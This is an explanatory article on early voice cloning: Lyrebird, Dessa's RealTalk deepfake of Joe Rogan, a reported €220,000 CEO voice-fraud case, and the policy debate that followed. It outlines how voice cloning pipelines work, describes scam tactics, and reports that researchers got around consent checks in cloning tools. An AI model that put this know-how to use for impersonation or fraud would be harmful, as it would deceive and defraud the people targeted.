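# Dessa's 2019 Joe Rogan voice deepfake: public reaction and the early debate on voice cloning

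## Lyrebird in 2017 and the first public argument over voice cloning

In May 2019 Dessa, an artificial intelligence company in Toronto, published a video in which a computer-generated copy of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice talked about forming a chimpanzee hockey team and life as a simulation. Vice reported that Dessa's engineers had typed the words. Axios (2019) judged that the capability already existed but the quality was new. People remember the recording for that quality and for Dessa's stated aim of warning the public.

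The argument over whether to make voice-cloning tools public began in 2017, two years before Dessa's Rogan deepfake, with Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up that planned to let anyone use its software. Dessa later did not release its own system, RealTalk.

Synthetic media are audio, video, images or text that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word had a narrower sense when it appeared in late 2017 on the forum site Reddit, where users were putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) extended it to cover every kind of highly realistic digital falsification, including sound. They also named the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake because fakes are known to exist.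 Voice cloning means training or prompting a speech model with recordings of one person to generate new words in that person's voice.

### How software copies a voice

Text-to-speech software turns typed text into spoken audio. According to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, the assistants of 2017, such as Siri and Alexa, did this by joining words and phrases recorded by one performer, so a new voice required new recordings of every word the device might need.

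Neural text-to-speech usually works in two stages. In the first, a neural network takes in text, often as phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), and predicts a spectrogram, an image of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing loudness. The network learns to do this from hours of transcribed recordings. This stage determines pronunciation, rhythm and intonation.

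A spectrogram holds less detail than the finished audio. One common format stores about 6,900 numbers per second (80 frequency bands in about 86 columns), while the audio may have 22,050. A spectrogram also omits phase, the exact alignment of the sound waves. The second stage, the vocoder, fills in the missing information and turns the spectrogram into a playable waveform. A weak first stage tends to produce odd stress and halting rhythm, while a weak vocoder tends to produce buzzing or ringing.

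To clone a voice, developers either train the network further on recordings of the person or give it a short list of numbers that describes how the person sounds. Much of what the network has already learned, such as how English spelling relates to sound, applies to every speaker, so the new recordings only need to supply what is distinctive about that person's voice.

### One minute of audio

Lyrebird's founders, Alexandre de Brébisson, Kundan Kumar and Jose Sotelo, were doctoral students at MILA, a machine-learning laboratory at the University of Montréal, where the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio advised them. In late April 2017 they posted clips of synthetic speech in the voices of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. In one, which NPR played on air in *New Software Can Mimic Anyone's Voice*, the three synthetic voices discuss Lyrebird. In another, the synthetic Trump voice says "I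 am not a robot" several times, with a different intonation each time. De Brébisson told Lomas (2017), in *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era*, that the page had 100,000 visits in a day.

The company said that one minute of a person's speech was enough to copy the voice. But according to NVIDIA's *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio*, Lyrebird had first trained its network on two speakers, a man and a woman, who had each read ten hours of audiobooks. De Brébisson told Scientific American that voices "share a lot of information", so a system that has learned several voices learns the next one quickly. He also told Lomas that a minute did not contain all of a voice's "DNA" and that more data would improve the result significantly.

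Reporters often compared Lyrebird's one minute of audio with the twenty minutes that Adobe's VoCo needed. Adobe had shown VoCo, a research prototype, in November 2016, and The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) reported that it could make a speaker "say anything". The technical paper, Jin, Mysore and colleagues' *VoCo* (2017), described a more limited tool for correcting recorded narration, which could add only a word or a short phrase. An ordinary synthetic voice spoke the new word, and the program then searched 20 to 40 minutes of the narrator's own speech for matching snippets and stitched them together. In one example, it changed "sixteen" to "seventeen" using pieces of "else", "seventy", "want" and "seen". The two figures therefore apply to different tasks, since Lyrebird generated whole sentences, though they sounded worse than VoCo's inserted words.

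The published verdicts on Lyrebird's clips came from journalists and outside experts, not from a listening test, so it is hard to put a number on how much worse the clips were. Lomas heard a "metallic rasp". The NPR presenter David Greene said the voices were "not good enough to fool anybody yet". Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that he noticed a buzz and a faint robotic sheen, and that the voices never breathed or smacked their lips. He said those sounds carry meaning in conversation, and their absence made it possible to tell the fakes from real speech.

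Jin and colleagues played sentences to paid online listeners, warned them that a computer might have changed one word, and asked whether each recording was original. Listeners accepted VoCo's automatic edits as original 57% of the time for female voices and 68% for male ones. Those edits changed single words in otherwise genuine sentences, and nobody had shown a similar result for a whole invented speech. In 2017 Lyrebird demonstrated a recognisable likeness made from very little audio. Convincing forgeries were still to come, though de Brébisson expected that within "a matter of years" nobody would be able to tell artificial speech from the real thing.

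### The case for release

The founders published an ethics statement on the same website, conceding many of the points critics would later make. They wrote that their software cast doubt on voice recordings, which courts treat as strong evidence, and that it could be used to mislead diplomats, commit fraud or steal identities. Their remedy was to make the technology available to anyone, so that everyone would soon know it existed.

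Lyrebird made other parts of the argument in interviews and in later versions of the statement. De Brébisson told Lomas that if Lyrebird held back, "others will do it in the future", possibly with bad intentions or in secret. By January 2018 the company was promising to introduce the technology "incrementally so that society can adapt to it", as quoted in The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018). By 2019, according to a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Lyrebird was calling the technology "inevitable" and asking readers to doubt whether other developers' intentions would be "as sincere as ours". Lyrebird's overall argument was that somebody would build voice cloning whatever it did, and might have worse intentions, so the public would be safer getting the technology early and openly and learning to distrust recordings.

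The claim that voice cloning was inevitable has held up best. ETF Trends quoted Sotelo as saying of technology, "It's not possible to stop it." Less than a year after Lyrebird released its clips, New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018) described the Chinese company's rival system. Chesney and Citron explained that governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because plutonium is scarce and tangible, but deepfakes are harder to contain because they depend on knowledge, which academics and companies have their own motives to publish.

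A developer can still choose not to release what it builds. Adobe never released VoCo. OpenAI developed a cloning tool called Voice Engine in late 2022 and in 2024 was still holding back its general release, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Release Of Voice Cloning Tool, Amid Election Concerns* reported. Like Lyrebird, OpenAI spoke of how society could adapt, but it drew the opposite conclusion. Withholding a tool can at most delay the spread of voice cloning, and in 2019 the Washington Post described several voice-mimicking systems as freely available on the web. But a delay is useful if banks, courts and telephone companies use it to prepare, and Lyrebird's argument did not take that into account.

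The argument that people with worse intentions could develop the technology is weaker, because most of the harms in the ethics statement require only a malicious user, not a malicious developer. Few swindlers in 2017 could have trained a neural network, and an open release would remove the need to, however sincere its developers were. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, told the Washington Post in 2019 that the technology was by then within reach of "any lay criminal who's got creativity to spare".

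A developer's good intentions matter where they change the product, and Lyrebird's did to some extent. The Next Web's reviewer, trying the public beta, had to read 30 sentences aloud from the screen, so he could not upload a minute of Kim Jong-un speaking in a video. The Washington Post later wrote that anyone could make a voice by uploading a minute of speech, but the reviewer's account is better evidence because he had used the tool. Lyrebird also offered to examine suspect recordings. But it offered to make high-quality copies of the voice of anyone who gave permission, and the reviewer could not find out how it would check that permission.

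The whole case for wide release depends on the public adapting to voice cloning. Sotelo compared cloned voices to doctored photographs. He told KQED's *Coming Soon* that anyone who sees a picture of him standing on the moon will assume it is fake, because people know about image-editing software. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed a centre for law and technology at the University of California, Berkeley, answered in the same report that people treat transparency as "magic pixie dust", with a company disclosing what it is doing and assuming that the public will then protect itself. She asked, "What kind of self-help are you going to do?"

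Her question is hardest to answer for a telephone call, because the listener can't take a day to look for the original, as a viewer of the picture of the moon can. Schneier (2017), in *Forging Voice*, thought forged recordings were less dangerous than real-time forgery, in which an attacker on the line sounds like somebody the victim knows. He wrote that people constantly use voices to confirm identity, and he did not think they were ready for such attacks. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting under that post, made a better case for adaptation than Lyrebird had. He wrote that people at first trusted faxes as they trusted posted documents, but "wised up" after one or two frauds against banks, and that they would learn to check voices by other means as well. He may be right that people will adapt, but on his account they would learn from frauds that had already harmed the first victims.

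Knowing about voice clones does not enable people to detect them. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on two listening experiments, one on whether two clips came from the same person and one on whether a single clip was real. In *VIPBench* (2026), a study with 1,290 listeners, two genuine recordings of one speaker scored 0.69 for sounding like the same person, a genuine recording and a clone scored 0.59, and recordings of two different people scored 0.26. Listeners who know about cloning but cannot recognize a clone by ear can only check some other way or distrust everything.

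Chesney and Citron argued that Lyrebird's remedy, teaching the public about deepfakes, also helps liars. A sceptical public is readier to believe a guilty person who says that a real recording is fake, an effect that a Jotwell review of their article called a "perverse consequence". When Adobe proposed to watermark VoCo's output in 2016, a reporter at The Register raised a similar problem, wondering whether courts would then discount genuine recordings that had no watermark. In 2019 the effect Chesney and Citron described, known as the liar's dividend, was still a prediction. It is a drawback of every public warning, including Dessa's, but it weakens Lyrebird's case more, because awareness was the main benefit that the founders offered in return for the risks they had listed.

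Lyrebird also did not need to release its software to make people aware that a voice can be copied, because news outlets around the world had covered its April 2017 clips while the software was still unavailable to the public. Only the commercial plan, which would charge developers by the number of sentences they generated, required a release.

Charlotte Stanton, who ran the Silicon Valley office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, drew the opposite conclusion in the same Washington Post article, which was about a reported theft of €220,000 using a cloned voice. She said researchers "need to be more cautious" about releasing a tool as powerful as voice synthesis because it had clearly reached the point where people could misuse it. She also saw a tension in business between making the best product and thinking about its bad uses. She didn't specify what a cautious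 release would look like, but she asked developers to slow down, whereas Lyrebird had asked the public to adapt to the developers' timetable.

Lyrebird merged into Descript, a maker of audio-editing software, in September 2019. Descript (2019) announced that customers could clone only their own voices, because they had to record themselves reading randomly generated sentences. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested Descript and two other tools that required a set statement before cloning. Its researchers worked around the safeguard and obtained convincing copies of politicians' voices in most of their attempts.

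## Dessa's Joe Rogan voice and how the public received it

Dessa put the first RealTalk recordings on YouTube on 15 May 2019, with a blog post and an online quiz. Three of its engineers, Hashiam Kadhim, Joe Palermo and Rayhane Mama, had made them as an independent project, according to *Aping Joe Rogan*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Dessa released only recordings and kept RealTalk's model, code and training data to itself, whereas Lyrebird had planned two years earlier to give the public its software.

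The synthetic Rogan says his chimpanzee hockey team is on a strict diet of "bone broth and elk milk", recites tongue-twisters, and then talks about the simulation. The tongue-twisters were a harder test of the system than the jokes. Watson, Khanjani and Janeja (2021), in *Audio Deepfake Perceptions in College Going Populations*, later used one in a listening test because they expected the speed to be difficult for a speech model.

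Dessa described the video as "the most human-like voice synthesis to date", a line the music journalist Findlay quoted in *Joe Rogan's Voice Replicated By A.I. With Hilarious & Disturbing Accuracy*. Dessa added that the model had learned to produce breaths and mouth sounds, which Timo Baumann had found missing from Lyrebird's clips.

In its blog post, Dessa listed ways to misuse such a voice. A caller could pose as a relative to get personal information, an impostor could get into a secure building, and a faked recording of a politician could sway an election. Dessa also listed benefits, including automatic dubbing, better speech devices for people with Lou Gehrig's disease, and a workout app with a pep talk from Arnold Schwarzenegger, which Gizmodo's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds Eerily Like the Real Thing* reported with some amusement. Gizmodo's writer did not think the benefits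 outweighed the harms. The harms were predictions, and Dessa also predicted that a few seconds of audio would soon be enough to copy anyone's voice.

### How RealTalk worked

Dessa's co-founder Ragavan Thurairatnam outlined the design in the company's essay *We Just Created The Deepest Deepfake Yet. Here's Why* (2019). The engineering website Wevolver dates its copy 11 August 2019, but Thurairatnam refers to a New York Times article published the same day as the essay, and that article came out in late November.

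RealTalk had the usual two stages. The first was an attention-based sequence-to-sequence model, which reads a typed sentence and builds a spectrogram one slice at a time. For each slice, the attention component weights every part of the sentence, and the parts with the highest weights determine the next sound. If it weights the wrong parts, the system can skip or repeat words. The second stage was a modified version of WaveNet, a vocoder that calculates the waveform one sample at a time from the spectrogram and the samples it has already produced.

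The engineers trained the final version on eight hours of clean, transcribed audio, cut into about 4,000 clips, each of Rogan saying a single sentence. Thurairatnam said the clips were 7 to 14 seconds long, but these totals give an average of 7.2 seconds, so either most clips were close to the minimum or he rounded the figures. Gizmodo had assumed that Dessa could use thousands of hours of audio, since Rogan had released 1,299 episodes, most of them two to three hours long. Dessa used at most about 0.3% of that, though few people other than broadcasters and politicians had even eight hours of clean speech publicly available.

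The May recording was generated from typed text alone, as Vice reported. But Thurairatnam later wrote that Rogan's speech in the training data was much flatter than one of the published samples, and that the engineers had added extra intonation. A user who only typed a sentence might therefore have got flatter speech than in Dessa's best samples.

### How close the copy came

Visitors to the quiz heard eight clips, marked each one "Joe Rogan" or "Faux Rogan", and learned at once whether they were right. Vice's reporter got seven right. Someone guessing at random would get seven or more 3.5% of the time. The reviewer in HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI* got six after playing several clips more than once, and a random guesser would get six or more 14.5% of the time. Gizmodo's writer, who had heard a lot of Rogan over the years, failed the quiz and did not give a score.

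Three journalists' scores are not enough to show how often the cloned voice fooled people. Dessa could have collected thousands of answers through the quiz, but the company does not seem to have published any totals.

The reviewers agreed more about the voice's flaws. Vice's reporter noticed slight differences of inflection, the DeepLearning.AI item cited problems with rhythm and intonation, and Gizmodo's writer thought the voice sounded like Rogan reading an advertisement. These faults come from the first stage. None of the three complained of the buzz that listeners had heard in Lyrebird's clips, which suggests the vocoder accounted for much of the improvement over those clips.

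Nobody appears to have published a formal listening test of RealTalk. The nearest evidence is in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people playing an online game. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from sequence-to-sequence systems, the family RealTalk belonged to, and 61.3% of those from commercial services. They also mistook more than a third of the genuine recordings for fakes. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), listeners correctly identified cloned German voices only 37% of the time. That study left out "no idea" answers and gave hesitant ones half weight, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable, but they do show how much detection depends on the voice and the test.

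Axios wrote that the fake sounded "nearly true to life", and the evidence supports that description better than "indistinguishable". The danger may still be greater than the quiz results suggest, because players knew some clips were fake and could compare them with real ones. HotHardware's reviewer thought a single clip on social media would easily fool people.

### The press, the audience and Rogan

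The alarm in the coverage came partly from Dessa itself. Futurism's *This AI That Sounds Just Like Joe Rogan Should Terrify Us All* opened with a quote from the company's blog post, in which Alex Krizhevsky, Dessa's principal machine learning architect, called the recording "one of the coolest, but scariest, things" in artificial intelligence. Gizmodo quoted another line from the post, which called the prospect "pretty f*cking scary". Axios, which had described only the recording's quality as new, was more careful, noting that Dessa had not yet published any technical details.

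Vice made the most critical comment, noting that more start-ups were making their own fakes while stressing what fakes could do to society. Vice did not accuse Dessa of bad faith, but its comment applies to the company, which called its product the best in the world and warned people about it in the same week.

Cheat Sheet collected comments from YouTube and Instagram. One viewer looked forward to generating his own episodes of the podcast, and another called the recording "actually horrifying" because "you can set someone up so easily". A third joked that Rogan had actually said it all while on mushrooms and then forgotten.

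Rogan replied twice. Findlay reported in *Joe Rogan Responds To A.I. Voice Copy* that Rogan called the chimpanzee recording "terrifyingly accurate" on Instagram. He wrote that he had put out so much material that people could make him say anything they wanted, and that his position was to shrug "and just accept it". On 17 May he wrote on Twitter that this "could become a real problem" and that he was "flattered and honored that they chose my voice" for the warning. Maxim's *This Creepy, Ultra-Realistic Joe Rogan Deepfake Is the First of Its Kind* reprinted the tweet in November.

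### The November video

Shortly after the May release, David Barstow, a New York Times reporter with four Pulitzer Prizes, emailed Dessa to ask whether the company had thought of combining the synthetic voice with synthetic video, and whether a crew could film the attempt. Thurairatnam wrote that his team had already begun to consider it. The 25-minute programme, "Fake Believe", aired in the series *The Weekly* on 24 November 2019. According to the synopsis in TheTVDB's *Fake Believe* (2019), Rogan "unwittingly provided the inspiration".

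The engineers first made the audio with RealTalk. They then filmed an actor named Paul, whose build resembled Rogan's, and used FaceSwap, a common technique, to put Rogan's face on him. FaceSwap needed only one good video of Rogan. Syncing the audio and video was the hard part, because the actor had to match his lip movements, pace and expression to the recording. When an actor first got the lip movements right, he stared at one spot without blinking. Thurairatnam concluded that a deepfake good enough to fool everyone was "thankfully" still very hard to make.

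In the finished video, the fake Rogan says that his podcast will end on 24 December, ten years after the first episode. Dessa put a disclosure at the start, where the voice introduces itself as "Joe Fauxgan", and briefly showed the actor's own face. The announcement was still a riskier choice than the chimpanzees, because it was believable and anyone could have cut it out and posted it without the disclosure. Maxim wrote that the copy was close to a perfect impersonation but might unsettle some viewers, as almost-human figures do. It also repeated, without independent support, Dessa's claim to have made the world's first realistic combination of the two techniques.

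### The detector test

Dessa's detection work produced a more useful result than its claim to be first. Google had released a collection of deepfakes to help researchers build detectors. As Google Research explained in *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research*, the company filmed paid, consenting actors and used publicly available software to swap their faces. McLaughlin, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, counted 363 real videos of 28 actors and 3,068 manipulated ones.

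Dessa's engineers tested a detector trained on this collection. Metz (2019) reported in *Internet companies prepare to fight the 'deepfake' future* that it was almost perfect on Google's own videos but failed more than 40% of the time on deepfakes from around the internet. A detector learns whatever separates the fakes from the real videos in its training set, which can include studio lighting or traces of one program that other people's fakes do not share. The engineers fixed the problem by adding videos they found online to the training data.

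Metz did not report how many videos they used, or how often the detector wrongly flagged genuine ones. The result also does not apply to RealTalk, because the detector analyzed faces, not voices. Dessa released separate tools for fake audio the same autumn. But the main finding has lasted. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) also criticizes purpose-made collections because they can miss the characteristics of the fakes people circulate.

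The Ecosyste.ms software index entry *dessa-oss / DeepFake-Detection* shows that Dessa published the code of its improved video detector under an open licence. Other researchers could therefore check and extend the detector, but they could not do the same with the voice.

### Showing the voice and withholding the model

Thurairatnam argued that malicious people would soon use deepfakes as weapons and would move faster than careful companies, so people who understood the technology had to warn the public first. A convincing example would reach more people than a description. He counted more than two million views of the May video and coverage by journalists in over 20 countries. As with Lyrebird's clips, the warning did not require releasing the model, and a release would have equipped the people Dessa was warning about.

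Thurairatnam expected readers to compare this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had announced in February 2019 and was releasing in stages for fear of misuse. He thought voices were much more dangerous than text. To spread disinformation with GPT-2, he wrote, someone would have to build many fake news sites and then attract readers to them. But with RealTalk's tools, it "wouldn't be that hard" to scam individuals or disrupt democracy.

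His contrast holds for scams, because a caller with a familiar voice needs only one listener and no website. It is weaker for elections, because a forged speech has to reach an audience just as a forged article does. He also leaves out scams that use generated text in private messages, which need only one victim too.

It is less clear how much protection Dessa's secrecy gave. RealTalk's outline closely matches that of Tacotron 2, a published system that NVIDIA describes as a sequence-to-sequence network followed by a modified WaveNet. NVIDIA also supplied step-by-step instructions for reproducing its own version, which had a different vocoder, and a skilled team could start from those. Dessa withheld the tuning, the cleaned data and the finished model of Rogan's voice, so its decision protected him more directly than it protected anyone else.

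As far as the public record shows, Rogan had no say in the May release. Findlay wrote that Rogan did not appear to have consented, and Thurairatnam did not mention asking him. Rogan's good humour afterwards did not amount to permission, particularly since he explained it by saying that he could not prevent such copies. Dessa could have cloned a willing volunteer or asked Rogan first. A stranger's voice would have drawn less attention, which supports choosing a celebrity but does not show that Dessa could not ask one.

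The objection that Dessa sought publicity is harder to judge, because nobody can warn the public without publicity. Dessa sold artificial intelligence to large organisations and stood to gain from looking capable. Thurairatnam admitted that he worried about coming across as an "evil genius" and called The New York Times "the ultimate soapbox for our message". Some of Dessa's work, such as the quiz and the detector code, clearly served the warning, but the superlatives and the race to be first did more for the company's reputation than for the warning. Thurairatnam defended the race by saying that being first gave Dessa control over the message.

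### Whether warnings improve judgement

Dessa's argument assumes that awareness protects people, but experiments since 2019 give that assumption limited support. Watson and colleagues tested 53 students and found that those who already knew the term "deepfake" were no better than the others at spotting fake audio, although only a small group did not know the term.

A general warning that convincing fakes exist can also make people doubt genuine recordings. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two survey experiments. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested it with 275 Americans. Most watched a one-minute video of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. The video showed either the actor's original performance or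 the same performance with another man's face swapped in. Some participants first read a reminder that deepfake videos exist. On a scale from −3 to 3, the reminder lowered belief in the official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 for the fake video, and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real one. It did not significantly change whether viewers thought the video was fake.

The fall was larger for the fake, but this is weak evidence that warnings improved judgement, because each group had only about 40 people and the effect of warnings did not differ significantly between the two videos. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings altogether.

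Labelling a particular fake, as Dessa did with its own recordings, has a clearer effect. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, viewers who received a warning rated a deepfake as less reliable and more likely to be fake. But in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, labels did not help people see the irregularities for themselves, which suggests that learning one Rogan clip is artificial would not help a listener recognise another without a label.

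Teaching people what to look for helps them spot deepfakes, at least in pictures and for a short time. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of lesson on 1,200 participants. Untrained people identified 61% of fake images, and people who had seen written tips with example pictures identified 74%. An explanation of how AI makes images produced no significant gain. Neither did ten rounds of guessing with immediate feedback, which is close to what Dessa's quiz offered. Two weeks later, none of the groups did significantly better than the untrained one. The tests of whether the lessons reduced trust in real images were inconclusive.

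Practice may help more with audio. In Müller and Choong's game, which also gave immediate feedback, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15. Some of that rise may come from weaker players quitting, and eight clips would be too few for a listener to gain most of it. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun also reported that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes.

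Müller and Choong also compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Listeners caught nearly the same share of fakes in both games, 72.9% in the first and 71.2% in the second, but the share of real recordings they accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Critics of public warnings had predicted this change, but warnings may not be the cause, since the players were volunteers and the later game used newer collections of recordings. Metz reported signs of the same change as early as November 2019. Opponents of Gabon's president had dismissed a video of him as fake, and a Google engineer said deepfakes had let people reject otherwise convincing evidence.

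These experiments measured how people judge a clip, but did not test whether people who have heard of voice cloning are more likely to hang up and call back on a known number. Calling back would defeat the telephone scam on Dessa's list even if the cloned voice were perfect. Thurairatnam's essay urged companies like his to spread awareness, but gave readers no advice of this kind.

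## The reported 2019 chief-executive voice fraud and the policy debate that followed

A scam call of the kind Dessa warned about may have taken place two months before the company published its Rogan recording. In March 2019 a caller persuaded the head of a British energy company to send €220,000 to a bank account in Hungary. The victim thought he was speaking to his boss, the chief executive of the company's German parent. This was CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a company's chief and orders an employee to send money. It made the news because the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, believed the caller had used AI to copy the chief executive's voice.

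Newspapers reported the theft after Dessa's recording appeared, but the theft itself happened earlier, so the recording cannot have given the thieves the idea. Dessa never released RealTalk, so if the thieves did clone a voice, they used other software.

### The calls

The details come from two newspaper articles, The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) and a Washington Post report that the NZ Herald reprinted. Both relied mainly on Euler Hermes, which did not name the companies.

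According to the Post, the first call came late on a Friday afternoon. The caller addressed the director by name, told him that an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier would spare the company late-payment fines, and emailed him the financial details. The Journal adds that he had an hour to pay. After he sent the money, the thieves moved it from Hungary to Mexico and then to other places.

The articles differ on how the director discovered the fraud. The Journal reported three calls. In the second, the caller said that the parent company had reimbursed the British firm, and in the third, later the same day, the caller asked for another payment. The director became suspicious because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, and he did not pay again. According to the Post, he became suspicious after the second request for money and telephoned his boss, Johannes.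 While they were talking, the thieves rang again, and the director later wrote in an email that the fake Johannes "was demanding to speak to me."

Both accounts can be true if the thieves made a fourth call that the Journal left out. Neither article suggests that the sound of the voice gave them away. The director noticed a phone number and a missing payment, and according to the Post, he then called his boss. If he had called before paying, he would have prevented the whole loss.

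### Whether the thieves used AI

The insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the claim in full, which is good evidence that the theft happened. The evidence that AI produced the voice is much weaker, and almost all of it comes from Euler Hermes.

Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, told the Journal that the director had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. Antje Wolters, a spokeswoman, told the Post that the two men had spoken directly several times. The imitation must therefore have been good, but a person could have done it. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman (2020) pointed out that skilled impersonators can already mimic voices without AI and can hide their mistakes by creating a sense of urgency. The software of 2019 also reproduced melody rather badly, and even the Rogan voice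 had drawn criticism for this.

Kirsch believed that the thieves had used commercial software. He had copied his own voice with one such product and thought the result sounded real. His test showed that a criminal could have bought a suitable tool, and the Post cited Lyrebird as one that anyone could use, but this did not show that these thieves had bought one. Euler Hermes told the Post that it did not know which software they had used.

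Nobody recorded the call, so nobody could analyse the voice. The police investigation ended, and the insurer said investigators had identified no suspects. Neither newspaper mentions anything that would rule out a human mimic.

A live conversation would also have been difficult to fake with text-to-speech software, because someone has to type each reply or prepare it in advance. The Journal reported that it was unclear whether the attackers had used bots to respond to the director's questions. In July 2020 specialists still disagreed about whether a whole call could be faked. The security company Nisos wrote in *The Rise of Synthetic Audio Deepfakes* that the technology could not mimic an entire phone call, while Bateman wrote that a caller could control a realistic cloned voice in real time from a keyboard. A short, hurried demand would have been easier to fake than a long conversation.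 Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told the Post that some thieves explained away odd noises and slow replies by saying they were in a lift or a car, or rushing to catch a flight.

Either a cloned voice or a talented mimic could plausibly explain the theft. After describing the energy company's loss and some cases from Symantec, Nisos similarly wrote that without a recording and forensic analysis it was "unclear" whether the voices had been deepfakes.

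Other accounts were less careful. The Journal opened by stating that criminals had used AI, and only later wrote that they appeared to have done so. Bateman kept the word "apparently" but also introduced the case as documented. In January 2024, PropertyCasualty360's *FTC offering cash prizes for ideas to crack down on voice cloning* (2024) presented the cloned voice as fact and did not mention the insurer. Nisos was cautious about the audio but less careful with other details, dating the fraud to September 2019 and thinking the thieves had imitated a British executive.

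Symantec told the Post that it knew of at least three frauds in which criminals had mimicked executives' voices, one of them with losses in the millions of dollars. It did not name the victims or say whether the €220,000 theft from the energy company was one of the three. According to Nisos, Symantec later said that the criminals had trained their software on conference calls, YouTube videos and TED talks and had then phoned senior finance staff. Nisos could not find out whether Symantec had obtained any recordings.

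### The voicemail of June 2020

Investigators did have a recording of a later, failed attempt. In June 2020 an employee of a technology company received a voicemail from someone who claimed to be the chief executive and wanted help to "finalize an urgent business deal". The employee found the message suspicious and passed it to the legal department without calling back. The company brought in Nisos, which gave the audio to Vice for the article *Listen to This Deepfake Audio Impersonating a CEO in Brazen Fraud Attempt*.

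Nisos compared a spectrogram of the voicemail with one of an ordinary human voice in a similar recording. The voicemail had repeated sharp spikes where the human voice was smoother. It sounded choppy, but more like standard text-to-speech when the analysts played it at 1.2 times its speed. They also amplified it and found no background noise, whereas the human recording had faint traces. The phone number belonged to an internet telephone service and had no registered owner.

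This is much better evidence than the insurer had in 2019, and it makes it very unlikely that the message really came from the chief executive. It is less clear how the attacker made the recording. Dev Badlu, a Nisos researcher, told Vice that somebody seemed to have "chopped up" every word and pasted the pieces together. That sounds more like splicing real recordings than generating new speech with a trained model. The Journal had described splicing in 2019 as a separate method that would probably need many hours of audio. Nisos could not identify the software, and said it would need tens or hundreds of the attacker's other files to do so.

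Badlu's colleague Rob Volkert thought the voice sounded human but said it "doesn't sound like the CEO enough". By leaving a voicemail, the attacker avoided having to answer questions in a live conversation. Nisos advised employees to call the supposed speaker back on a number they already knew, or to ask about something an outsider could not know. Its researchers had asked about such attacks in a few online deepfake channels, where people were unsure whether they would be possible in the near future. Kirsch had believed that criminals were already buying the necessary software in 2019.

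### Congress and the fakes that everyone could see

Bateman's paper distinguished two kinds of synthetic media by their audience. Broadcast fakes go out to the public, usually through social media or the news, while narrowcast fakes go to one chosen target through a private channel, such as a phone call to a payroll officer. Platforms and fact-checkers have a chance to catch a broadcast fake, but hardly anyone monitors phone lines, text messages or email. Bateman thought policymakers had paid a great deal of attention to broadcast fakes and very little to narrowcast ones.

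The US House Intelligence Committee's hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019 fits his description. It took place four weeks after Dessa published the Rogan recording and before the €220,000 theft became public. According to the transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), no speaker named Dessa or Rogan. The chairman, Adam Schiff, played a clip of a Bloomberg Businessweek journalist's cloned voice. Schiff said that in the clip the journalist used the voice to tell his own mother that he had a virus.

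That fake was aimed at a narrow audience, and it was an effective example to show politicians. The members and witnesses then spent most of the next two hours on elections, foreign propaganda and a crudely slowed or altered video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi that had spread on Facebook, and no witness described a scam call.

The remedies they discussed suited fakes that circulate publicly. Danielle Citron, the law professor who had helped name the liar's dividend, wanted platforms to keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they moderated content reasonably. Clint Watts, who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, wanted platforms to label synthetic content and officials to rebut fakes quickly. David Doermann, who had run a media forensics programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said that with the right hardware he could check one video in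 15 or 20 minutes, and that the difficulty was checking millions. None of this would have helped the director in March 2019, because he was not on a platform and had no file to send to a laboratory.

The committee also returned to Lyrebird's question of whether developers should release their tools. Representative Chris Stewart asked if the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open source. Doermann said they should, because adversaries would learn the methods anyway and the public needed the tools for education. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, was more cautious, saying developers should consider different ways of releasing technology, though he wanted to preserve scientific openness. Citron said lessons about deepfakes should include the liar's dividend, so that people would also be wary of anyone who dismissed a real recording as fake.

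### The FTC workshop

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, addressed private calls at a workshop on voice cloning on 28 January 2020. The workshop's web page, *You Don't Say* (2020), gave two examples of scams that cloned voices might make harder to recognise. In one, a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble. In the other, a caller poses as an employee's boss and tells the employee to wire money at once. According to techyes' *FTC says the tech behind audio deepfakes is getting better*, an FTC spokeswoman said the agency began planning the event after learning that machine learning was rapidly improving voice clones.

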